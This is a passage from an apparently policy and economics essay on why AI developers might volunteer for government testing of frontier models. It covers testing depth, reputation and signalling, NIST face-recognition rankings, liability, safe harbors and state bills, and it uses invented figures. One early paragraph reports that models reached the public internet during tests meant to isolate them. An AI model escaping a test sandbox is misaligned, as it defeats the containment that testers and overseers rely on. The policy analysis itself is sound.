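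Private testers can also lose control of a model. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests that Irregular, a private security company, had meant to isolate. A developer deterred from using UK AISI by the July incident would not necessarily be safer with a private tester.

### When the developer knows more than the tester

Outsiders usually get access to a model late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, where staff may use them for a long time before anyone else does, and that there is much outsiders don't know about this use. The paper suggests that companies could share information about their internal systems with governments in exchange for things like better security. Under this proposal, the developer's knowledge is the valuable part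 of the bargain.

A developer can learn a lot about its model without government testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside firm, gave Astra 226 difficult challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defenses in place.

OpenAI's own experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and after another 12 it broke into the official release. It also found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI had therefore seen its model do something that Irregular, the outside firm, had not. But OpenAI's tests used different targets and up to 64 AI agents working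 together, so they don't show that Irregular was careless.

OpenAI also knew more about how to test such a model safely. Before the release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test Astra, and would give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier work.

A tester can narrow the gap if the developer shares what it knows. Anthropic gave government testers design documents, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers so they would know where to look. It found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries and long cooperation revealed problems that a single evaluation would miss. OpenAI likewise thinks ongoing testing can be more valuable than a one-off test before a launch. Both companies had already chosen to give deep access when they wrote this, so they are not neutral judges. Still, a tester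 who gets three days with a finished product is likely to repeat tests the developer has already run.

### Results that a developer can't read

The classified benchmark under the June 2026 executive order may give a developer's engineers little they can act on. The White House told officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little. If a developer learns only that its model crossed the threshold, it knows that the model is dangerous but not what to fix. The few employees with clearances might learn more but be unable to explain it to their colleagues.

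The nuclear classifier shows a way around this. A developer can run a program that recognizes dangerous conversations even if most of its engineers never learn the secrets behind it. This works best when the danger comes from conversations that a filter can block, and would help less with a model that behaves badly on its own.

The same order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real and set priorities for distributing patches. AI companies can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse could help a developer whose model finds more flaws than the developer can check, but the developer can get that help without letting anyone test the model.

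### When deeper testing is worth it

Let *q* be the chance that testing finds a serious flaw, *s* the chance that someone else would have found that flaw in time, and L what the flaw would otherwise cost the developer. The information is then worth

q × (1 − s) × L

less the cost of the repair. Suppose a shallow test has a 5% chance of finding such a flaw and a deep test has a 30% chance. The deep test costs the developer $15 million more, and repairs cost almost nothing. All of these figures are invented.

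| Situation | Value of shallow test | Value of deep test | Gain from going deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw would cost the developer $200m, and nobody else would find it | $10m | $60m | $50m |
| The same flaw, but private testers would find it 80% of the time | $2m | $12m | $10m |
| Nobody else would find the flaw, but it would cost the developer only $40m | $2m | $12m | $10m |

Deep testing is worth the extra $15 million to the developer only in the first situation. In the second, the government mostly repeats contractors' work. The third could involve a flaw that helps someone make a weapon, which would mostly harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The public might strongly want deep testing in that case, but the developer would not gain enough from the information to choose it.

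The incentive to volunteer is therefore strongest for flaws like the ones in ChatGPT Agent, which threatened paying customers and took a day to fix. It is weaker if the only remedy is to delay the model's release for three months. A developer may still want to know about such a danger, but acting on it would mean losing sales, and government officials would know about the danger too.

Sometimes a developer has only a simple question, such as whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the June order. A short test may answer that, and the developer learns little else that is useful by lending the model for the full 30 days. The same applies to a company that wants a second opinion on a result it already trusts.

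Useful information also doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep volunteering for tests. In 2025 Anthropic praised the British testers' work and encouraged other companies to follow its example. A year later, it left the testers out of the launch of Mythos 5.1.

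## Reputation with the public, officials, customers and investors

A developer that learns nothing new from a government test may still gain from it if other people trust the company more for taking part. How much more they should trust it depends on how hard the test is and who can see the result.

### When taking a test tells outsiders something

An action works as a signal if it reveals something about a person or company that outsiders can't see. In the economist Michael Spence's example from 1973, employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful at college. They can do so only if able people find degrees easier to get than others do.

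Government testing has to meet the same condition. Suppose customers would pay a developer $30 million more if they knew its model was safe. Suppose also that half of developers are careful, half are careless, and customers can tell them apart only by a government label. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of awarding the label.

| How a developer gets the label | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who gets it | What it is worth |
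|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the government test the model | $5m | $5m | Both | $15m |
| Pass an easy test | $8m | $12m | Both | $15m |
| Pass a hard test | $10m | $50m | Careful developers only | $30m |

The label is worth only $15 million in the first two rows because customers know that half the developers with one are careless. The hard test separates careful developers from careless ones, since a careless developer would have to spend $50 million on its model to earn $30 million. But this works only if customers see the result. If the government kept it secret, a careless developer could fail the hard test and still truthfully tell customers that it had taken part.

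American testing is closest to the first row. NIST announces the agreements, but most results are confidential, so outsiders learn that a company took part but little about how thorough the testing was or how the company did. Taking part is still weak evidence that a developer's model isn't badly flawed, because a developer with a badly flawed model has more to fear from testers. However, that developer can limit what the testers see and still appear in the announcement.

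### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may publish even mediocre results without any law requiring it, through a process economists call unraveling. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 has a reason to publish. The developers still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain.

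The argument assumes that publishing is free, that companies can't fake a score, and that customers notice when a company is silent and know it has a score it hasn't published. If publishing costs a developer as much as 10 points are worth, those scoring below 20 stay silent. A developer scoring exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because publishing leaves it with 20 minus the cost, and the silent group's average is 10. If publishing is free but half of all developers have never taken the test, and customers can't tell which, developers scoring below about 41 can stay silent and pass as untested.

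Government testing of AI models meets few of these assumptions. A frontier model doesn't get a single score, and a developer can't publish a classified result even if it is favorable, so customers can't conclude that a developer that publishes nothing did badly. Developers can also choose which findings to describe, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 accounts of government testing.

The argument is stronger for participation itself, which a company can announce at almost no expense. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, so people noticed when it did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* listed the lack of that test among the reasons for growing scrutiny of the company. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record by citing "some of the strongest safeguards in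 the industry", and the company pointed to its own testing. A developer that had never worked with the institute would probably have attracted less attention, which gives developers a small reason not to start working with it.

### A name that members share

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, who studied the environmental standard ISO 14001, think of a voluntary program as a club whose name works like a brand. One member's use of the name doesn't limit another's, and the club can keep non-members from using it. The name is valuable only while outsiders believe members behave better than other companies.

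Because every member shares the club's name, each is tempted to join and then do very little. If enough members do this, or if one causes a scandal, the name loses value for all of them. Potoski and Prakash therefore think a club needs rules and a way to enforce them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had many rules but at first no outside checks.

CAISI has announced no standard that a developer must meet to keep its agreement. If a model it had tested later helped criminals attack a hospital, "tested by CAISI" would be less reassuring on every other model. This risk gives careful developers a reason to want stricter terms for everyone. The reason is fairly weak at present because the program has only five announced members, all of them famous. Customers probably already have opinions about OpenAI and Microsoft and don't need the CAISI label to judge them.

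### Face recognition, where NIST publishes the scores

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has long run another voluntary testing program whose results anyone can read. Developers of face recognition software send NIST their algorithms, and the agency measures how accurately they match photographs. Anyone in the world can take part, and NIST names and ranks the algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. Craig Watson, an Image Group manager at NIST, told Scientific American that the agency wanted users and policymakers "to see those results and decide for themselves".

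NIST tests each algorithm as a black box, running the software a developer submits without examining how it works. It withholds most of the test images so that developers can't train on them. Under NIST's current rules, a developer may submit a new version to the main tests every four months.

Publication has not deterred developers from taking part. A 2018 NIST report covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers, though NIST's next report put the number of developers at 41. In the following round, seven developers dropped out and nine joined, and NIST thought participants made up a substantial majority of the industry. Some years later, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* reported that more than 300 developers had submitted 1,014 algorithms. Neurotechnology, a participant, has since counted 451 developers in NIST's table for one kind of test alone, which checks whether two photographs show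 the same person. New developers were still joining in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Developers probably take part mainly to win sales. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls an evaluation "table stakes", if not an explicit requirement, for many public and private contracts. Companies also advertise their results. ROC (2025) used its scores to promote itself as the leading American-made option for border checks and large investigations. A second reason is to improve their software. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, quotes an explanation that developers learn what their software can do and then try better methods.

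Even mediocre results can be worth publicizing. An algorithm from Entrust rose from 289th place to 178th in one category, and Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* presented this as good news. This is roughly what Grossman and Milgrom would predict, because a buyer might assume worse about a company with no ranking.

Unraveling was incomplete, however. IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence* reported that Microsoft took part in the test while Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM stayed away. In one speech, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, mentioned its high scores and called for a law requiring other companies to let outsiders test their products. A company that does well in a voluntary test has an interest in making it compulsory for its rivals, though Smith may also have thought the law was right.

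Amazon said in 2019 that it was very interested in standardized tests, but that NIST's was for a simple computer vision model, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Campaigners at Privacy SOS noted that 99 other vendors had managed to package their software for NIST, and concluded that Amazon was protecting its reputation. They took Amazon's absence from the test as a bad sign, as the theory predicts. But they already opposed the technology, and there is no good evidence that Amazon's customers agreed with them. A well-known company may be able to do without a ranking that a small vendor needs.

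Face recognition is also easier to test in public than frontier AI. Publishing a score for matching photographs doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and that one number covers much of what a buyer wants to know. Still, NIST has published assessments of Chinese AI models whose developers never signed an agreement, so it evidently can report some findings about a dangerous technology, and it could do the same for its American partners without publishing the methods.

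### Officials

Officials see far more of the testing than anyone else, so deep testing is more likely to impress them than any other audience. A developer can hide its model's weaknesses from customers more easily than from someone who has spent a month attacking the model. Members of EPA's Performance Track valued a good relationship with regulators too.

Some developers that seem to volunteer for the sake of their reputation may have little choice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called the White House arrangement a system of "soft compliance". Ji thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

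Testing also gives a company little protection if officials dislike it for other reasons. Anthropic was one of the first two developers to sign an agreement, yet it has been in conflict with Washington for most of 2026. When it applied to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from powerful politicians. It said it could face investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts or visa problems for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Two years of cooperation did not prevent the conflict, though refusing testing might have made it worse.

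### The public

The public mostly has to judge developers by their promises and by what they publish, and two studies measured how much they publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledges (Apple signed in 2024). They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company shares information with the government, and searched for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

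The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple got 13%. All 16 could still say that they had made the same commitments to the president, which concealed these large differences. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the first group was already doing.

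A zero in this study means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a secretive company could keep all its promises and still score badly. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the average can't exceed 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none got more than two-thirds.) Some high scores are just as misleading. Many companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make any.

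Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Google and Microsoft signed agreements in May 2026, so they would now score by the same rule. The point depends only on whether a company has such an arrangement, so a developer gets the same point for shallow testing as for deep testing.

The other study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers transparency in general. It scored 13 developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, risks and model use. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from the method, because the researchers had changed many of the questions and several developers, including Anthropic, did not submit a report as most had the year before. In some cases, though, a company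 had stopped disclosing certain information.

The index found that companies usually published evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before release.

The five largest American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If that is also true of government testing, public opinion will lead a developer to sign an agreement but will do very little to make the testing more thorough.

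### Business customers

A bank that builds its services on an AI model has more reason than most people to ask how safe the model is. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that business customers reward openness. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored in the middle.

Business customers also like certificates they recognize. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* advertises that the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Government testing provides no similar certificate for a purchasing manager to put on a checklist.

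Customers will tolerate only so much interruption for the sake of safety. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when the two companies released new models in early September, Anthropic promised that its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean weaker protection, because a better filter makes fewer mistakes. But if testers find a weakness and the developer responds with a stricter filter, paying customers may be the first to complain.

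A customer may care more about whether the government will let the product stay on sale. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. If testing makes a sudden suspension less likely, it benefits even customers who never see the results.

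### Investors

Investors have the same worry on a larger scale. Days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut the company down as a problem for its planned share sale. In early October, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the company itself was warning of lost revenue and harm to its reputation.

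Anthropic published the document, called an S-1, on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. Stanciuc reports that these include the White House's framework for testing models before release, the Pentagon case, a possible return of export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Anthropic thus told investors that the framework might hurt its business. This is weaker evidence of Anthropic's opinion of the framework than it seems, because companies use this part of an S-1 to list whatever could go wrong, so as to protect themselves from lawsuits.

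Anthropic does not seem to have used its caution as a major selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes from a close reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found that Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company, but wanted other measures to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry. If so, Anthropic is offering investors deeper inspection and promising not to fall behind its rivals, which fits the view that developers object most to delay.

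Nobody has measured whether testing affects a developer's share price, but even a small effect would matter. For a company worth a trillion dollars, a 0.1% increase would be $1 billion, many times what it spends on helping testers. OpenAI was at an earlier stage of going public in September, so investors may later be able to compare how the two companies describe the same framework.

### Staff

A developer's employees are hard to replace, and some choose an employer for its attitude to safety. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned within months. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. City AM reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly backed Coxon's comments.

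The case suggests that a reputation for safety helps a company hire, and that it can lose people who stop believing in that reputation. But this is only one resignation, and Coxon's complaint was about the race itself, which CAISI testing would not have stopped. Employees can also see what testers get, so an agreement won't impress engineers who know that the testers arrived two days before launch, even if it impresses newspaper readers. A developer that wants to please its staff therefore has some reason to allow deeper testing.

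### Promises that others can check later

Even a modest public promise can be useful, because people can hold the company to it later. The 2023 White House pledges had no penalties and no system for checking compliance, but Wang and colleagues could still score companies against them two years later because the companies had signed a public text. Journalists used the promises made at Bletchley Park to show how little early access British testers were getting in 2024.

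Scores can also help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index that rated telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. The research drew on internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information.

The reply works only if the promise is precise enough to break. One of the 2023 pledges committed companies "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, so Wang and colleagues had to give credit for almost any constructive step. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report within six months what they have done and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

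Developers have since made or proposed somewhat more specific promises. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers to test for four categories of risk, publish a summary of the results, and issue a broader risk report at least every six months. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed in September, now has deadlines, so outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whether it has met them. But no developer has publicly promised government testers a particular amount of time with its latest model, so outsiders don't yet have a promised amount to compare with the time testers got.

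## Liability for what tests reveal, and what a safe harbor would change

When a test finds a flaw, the developer can fix it before anyone gets hurt. But the test also creates a record that the developer knew about the flaw, and if someone is hurt later, that person's lawyers will want it as evidence. A developer may therefore prefer a shallow test or no test at all.

### How a test becomes evidence

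Most American injury claims are based on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge this partly by what a company knew or should have known. Before a trial, the people suing can demand the company's emails and test reports. A report describing the danger makes it much easier to prove that the company knew, and if a jury thinks the company deliberately ignored a danger, it can often award punitive damages on top of compensation.

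Government testing makes such a record harder to keep private. If a company has its lawyers commission its own tests, it can sometimes withhold the results from the other side in a lawsuit. But most American courts hold that a company gives up this protection by showing the results to a government agency. The June 2026 executive order requires confidentiality when the government has access to a model, but this would not normally stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its copy of the testers' findings. Classified findings are probably safer, because the government can object to their use in court.

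*Choosing Ignorance* (1997), an article by Wendy Wagner in the Cornell Law Review, argues that manufacturers of toxic products can usually avoid liability by doing no safety research, since neither plaintiffs nor government research programs are likely to do it for them. A manufacturer that does the research may discover a long-term risk and give plaintiffs the evidence they need. The article partly blames the courts, which do not reliably protect manufacturers even when their testing is exemplary.

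Ignorance of a product's dangers is less useful to an AI developer than to a chemical manufacturer. Showing that a chemical causes cancer may take twenty years and an expensive study, but a plaintiff's expert can try to reproduce a model's dangerous answer in an afternoon if the model is still available. Members of the public also test popular models constantly, often to show off.

Courts can also treat a failure to check for danger as negligence. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about by radio. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible for not having them. If nearly every large developer lets the government test its models, a developer that refuses will have trouble arguing that such testing is unreasonable to expect. Liability therefore gives developers some reason to join a program,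 as well as a reason to keep the testing shallow.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Economists have studied a similar problem in which customers, rather than courts, respond to test results. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) showed that a seller may stop testing its product if the law requires it to disclose the results.

Suppose customers would pay $100 million for a model they knew was sound and $40 million for one they knew was flawed, and the model is equally likely to be either. Testing is free, and customers can't tell whether the developer has done any.

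If the law doesn't require disclosure, customers assume that a silent developer has tested its model and is hiding a bad result, so they offer $40 million. The developer therefore tests the model and publishes the result only if it is good, which earns $70 million on average.

If the law requires developers to disclose test results, a silent developer must not have tested. Customers offer it the average, $70 million, which is at least as much as it would expect to earn by testing. If a bad result would also cost it $10 million in lawsuits, testing earns only $65 million on average. The developer is then better off not testing, and customers learn nothing from a law meant to inform them.

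This result depends on three strong assumptions: testing is free, customers draw the right conclusion from silence, and the authorities catch anyone who hides a result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops the first assumption and lets testing cost some firms more than others. A firm with a bad result can then stay silent and pass as untested, so firms test more when disclosure is voluntary. A duty to disclose weakens the incentive to test but doesn't remove it, since a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price.

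In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes firms reveal the bad news they have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more information, so customers hear more good news. The same holds if firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm even if it was careful, customers are always compensated and the disclosure rule makes no difference. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms facing negligence claims take the right amount of care and so never lose in court. Their model therefore leaves out a company's fear that a test report will make it look negligent.

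Joining a government program is much like accepting a duty to disclose to officials, because the developer agrees, before anyone knows the result, to let them see it. The theory predicts that a developer will do its deepest testing alone and offer the government something shallower. OpenAI doesn't fit this prediction very well, since it published its own experts' finding that GPT-6 Astra could break into a widely used browser. However, outsiders can't tell how many results a company has left unpublished.

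A government can avoid the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. As Polinsky and Shavell note, this works only to the extent that the regulator knows which tests to require. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to check how long the cables last.

### An invented example: a $12 million repair

Suppose a model has a flaw that testing would find. The flaw has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 million. Fixing it costs $12 million, so the repair is worth making for society.

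If the developer never tests and the harm occurs, a court holds it liable 30% of the time, so its expected liability is 30% of $20 million, or $6 million. If it tests, finds the flaw and doesn't fix it, the report makes liability certain, and its expected liability rises to the full $20 million. A developer that tests will therefore fix the flaw, but testing and fixing together cost $12 million. The developer saves $6 million by not testing, and the public bears most of the risk.

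The table shows how different legal rules would change the developer's costs.

| Legal rule | Doesn't look | Looks and fixes | Looks and leaves it | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $6m | $12m | $20m | Not looking |
| Liability is certain, tested or not | $20m | $12m | $20m | Looking and fixing |
| Plaintiffs can't use test results | $6m | $12m | $6m | Not fixing, whether it looks or not |
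| Immunity for the flaw if the model was tested | $6m | $12m | $0 | Looking and leaving it |
| Safe harbor worth $7m, only if it fixes what it finds | $6m | $5m | $20m | Looking and fixing |

The developer would make the opposite choice if it were certain to be held liable, or if the chance were anything above 60%, because ignorance would then cost more than the repair.

The last two rows show safe harbors, legal provisions that protect a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions, but the two have opposite effects. Immunity for the flaw itself benefits only a developer that leaves the flaw in place, since a fixed flaw won't hurt anyone. To make fixing the flaw attractive, a safe harbor has to remove more than $6 million of other potential liability, such as claims over dangers that the testers looked for and missed.

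The example assumes that the flaw exists and that the developer can pay for the harm. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the flaw exists, the expected advantage of not looking falls to $2 million, and a smaller safe harbor would be enough. A harm of $1 billion would not bankrupt the largest developers, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability has less influence on precautions against a catastrophe that would ruin the company.

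### What happened with environmental audits

American companies raised the same complaint about environmental audits, in which they check whether their own sites obey the law. If an audit found a violation, they said, the government could use the report against them. EPA responded with its Audit Policy, which took effect in January 1996, and revised it in 2000.

Under the policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It has to report the violation within 21 days, normally correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. EPA excludes repeat offenses and violations that did serious harm. A company that meets every condition except the one on systematic auditing gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part. EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

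EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. If a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and would normally pay a $500,000 penalty on top of that, EPA may collect the $200,000 and waive the penalty, so the company gains nothing by delaying the filter and confessing later. People who live next to the factory can still sue, because the policy does not bind them.

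More than twenty states went further by passing audit privilege laws, beginning with Oregon in 1993. A privilege keeps the audit report out of court, while an immunity law excuses the company from penalties for violations it reports and corrects. EPA opposed the broader laws because they could hide evidence of serious wrongdoing, and it pressed states such as Texas to narrow theirs.

The policies had modest effects. In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported under the Audit Policy with those EPA found itself, and concluded that the reported ones were mostly minor, often involving paperwork. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have reported the ones that were least damaging to disclose. The second possibility would be a warning for AI testing, where the rare serious finding matters most.

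Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. A 1998 evaluation for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that state audit laws led companies to audit or report more. The results differ partly because the 1998 evaluation covered state laws in general, while Short and Toffel studied disclosures to the EPA.

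In a later study, published in 2011, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves went on to obey the law better and improve their environmental performance. They did so even though regulators inspected them less, but fewer inspections also find fewer violations, so the improvement is less certain. These facilities may also have been planning to improve anyway.

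Environmental audits are an encouraging precedent for a narrow safe harbor that requires a company to report and repair what it finds. They are a worse precedent for AI developers, because factories audited themselves to avoid inspectors and fines. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, over 90% of the companies that did audits said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. CAISI has no inspectors, so a safe harbor would spare American AI developers much less punishment.

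### A possible trap for chemical companies

The Audit Policy concerned violations of existing rules. EPA's High Production Volume Challenge, which began in 1998, is closer to AI testing because companies volunteered to produce new information about risks. EPA asked chemical companies for basic health and environmental data on chemicals made in or imported into the United States in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. EPA would then publish the data.

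In 2005 the legal scholar David Case argued that the program could be a "tort liability trap" (tort law covers claims for injuries). A company that volunteered might give plaintiffs the first sign that its chemical was harmful, and they could cite the data to argue that the chemical had made them ill, or that the company should have warned people or done further tests. The data came from screening tests, which show whether a chemical deserves closer study and seldom prove that it injured anyone, but a jury might not understand this distinction.

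Case described the danger of lawsuits but didn't count them. Companies still agreed to sponsor more than 2,000 chemicals, so the danger evidently didn't stop the industry from joining. But EPA had also said it might require tests for chemicals that nobody sponsored, and a company that expects to have to test may as well volunteer. The program asked only for basic data, so we can't tell much from it about whether companies would have accepted deeper studies.

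AI developers run a smaller risk in one respect, since CAISI keeps most of its findings confidential while EPA published the chemical data. To get CAISI's findings, a plaintiff first has to sue and persuade a court to order disclosure. But a finding about a model may be much more specific than the result of a chemical screening test. If a report describes the exact request that defeats a safeguard, and a criminal later uses the same request, the developer will struggle to argue that it had only a vague warning.

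### California drops its safe harbor

California came closest to offering AI developers a safe harbor for certification. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a plan to let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Under the original bill, certification would have been a defense against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

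The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The harshest penalty would have been the certifier losing its designation.

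The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill. Business groups disliked its vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, while the attorneys objected to the immunity. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, which weakened its case. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill.

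McNerney agreed to a weaker version in April 2025. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. That version also stalled. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again in 2026 with changes, including to the type of legal protection.

The bill became law on 9 September 2026 without a safe harbor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The law takes effect on 1 January, and a state agency has until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and a verifier may take payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

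The clause on lawsuits may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025 that a company could already tell a court it had met an industry standard, and that the court could decide how much that mattered. An audited developer can now cite a statute when it says it met a standard, but the other side will then presumably ask what the auditor found.

### Other American proposals

| Proposal | What a developer has to do | Protection it would get | Status |
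|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California, as introduced | Have a private body certify the model | Immunity except for intentional misconduct | Replaced |
| SB 813, California, as enacted | Nothing; audits are optional | None, though a court may consider an audit | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| HB 628, Ohio | Have a licensed private body verify the model | A strong presumption against liability | Introduced December 2025 |
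| SB 3444, Illinois | Publish a safety plan | No liability for catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | In the state senate, February 2026 |
| RISE Act, federal | Publish documents about the model | Immunity for some errors when professionals use it | In committee |

Ohio's bill is the most carefully designed of these. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes a presumption that would cover only risks that the private verifier was licensed to verify and had verified. The developer of a model verified only for cybersecurity would get no protection if the model helped someone make a poison. An injured person could defeat the presumption by showing, among other things, that the developer had behaved recklessly, misled the verifier, failed to report a newly identified risk that it had to disclose, or failed to make a correction that the verifier ordered. Much as in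 the last row of the liability table, the developer keeps its protection only if it discloses and repairs.

The injured person would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, and also prove that it caused the injury. That would be hard for someone who has never seen the verifier's files. As of late February 2026, the bill's official history listed no action after its introduction.

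Illinois's SB 3444 would have required much less of developers. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It would have shielded developers from liability when a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including through chemical or nuclear weapons, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, they would have published a safety plan, which nobody would have enforced. An OpenAI spokesperson said this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

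The bill could also have discouraged testing. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that tested its model, found a danger and released the model anyway might lose the protection. A developer that never tested would be careless rather than reckless and would probably keep it. In the liability example above, keeping the protection would reduce the expected cost of not testing from $6 million to nothing.

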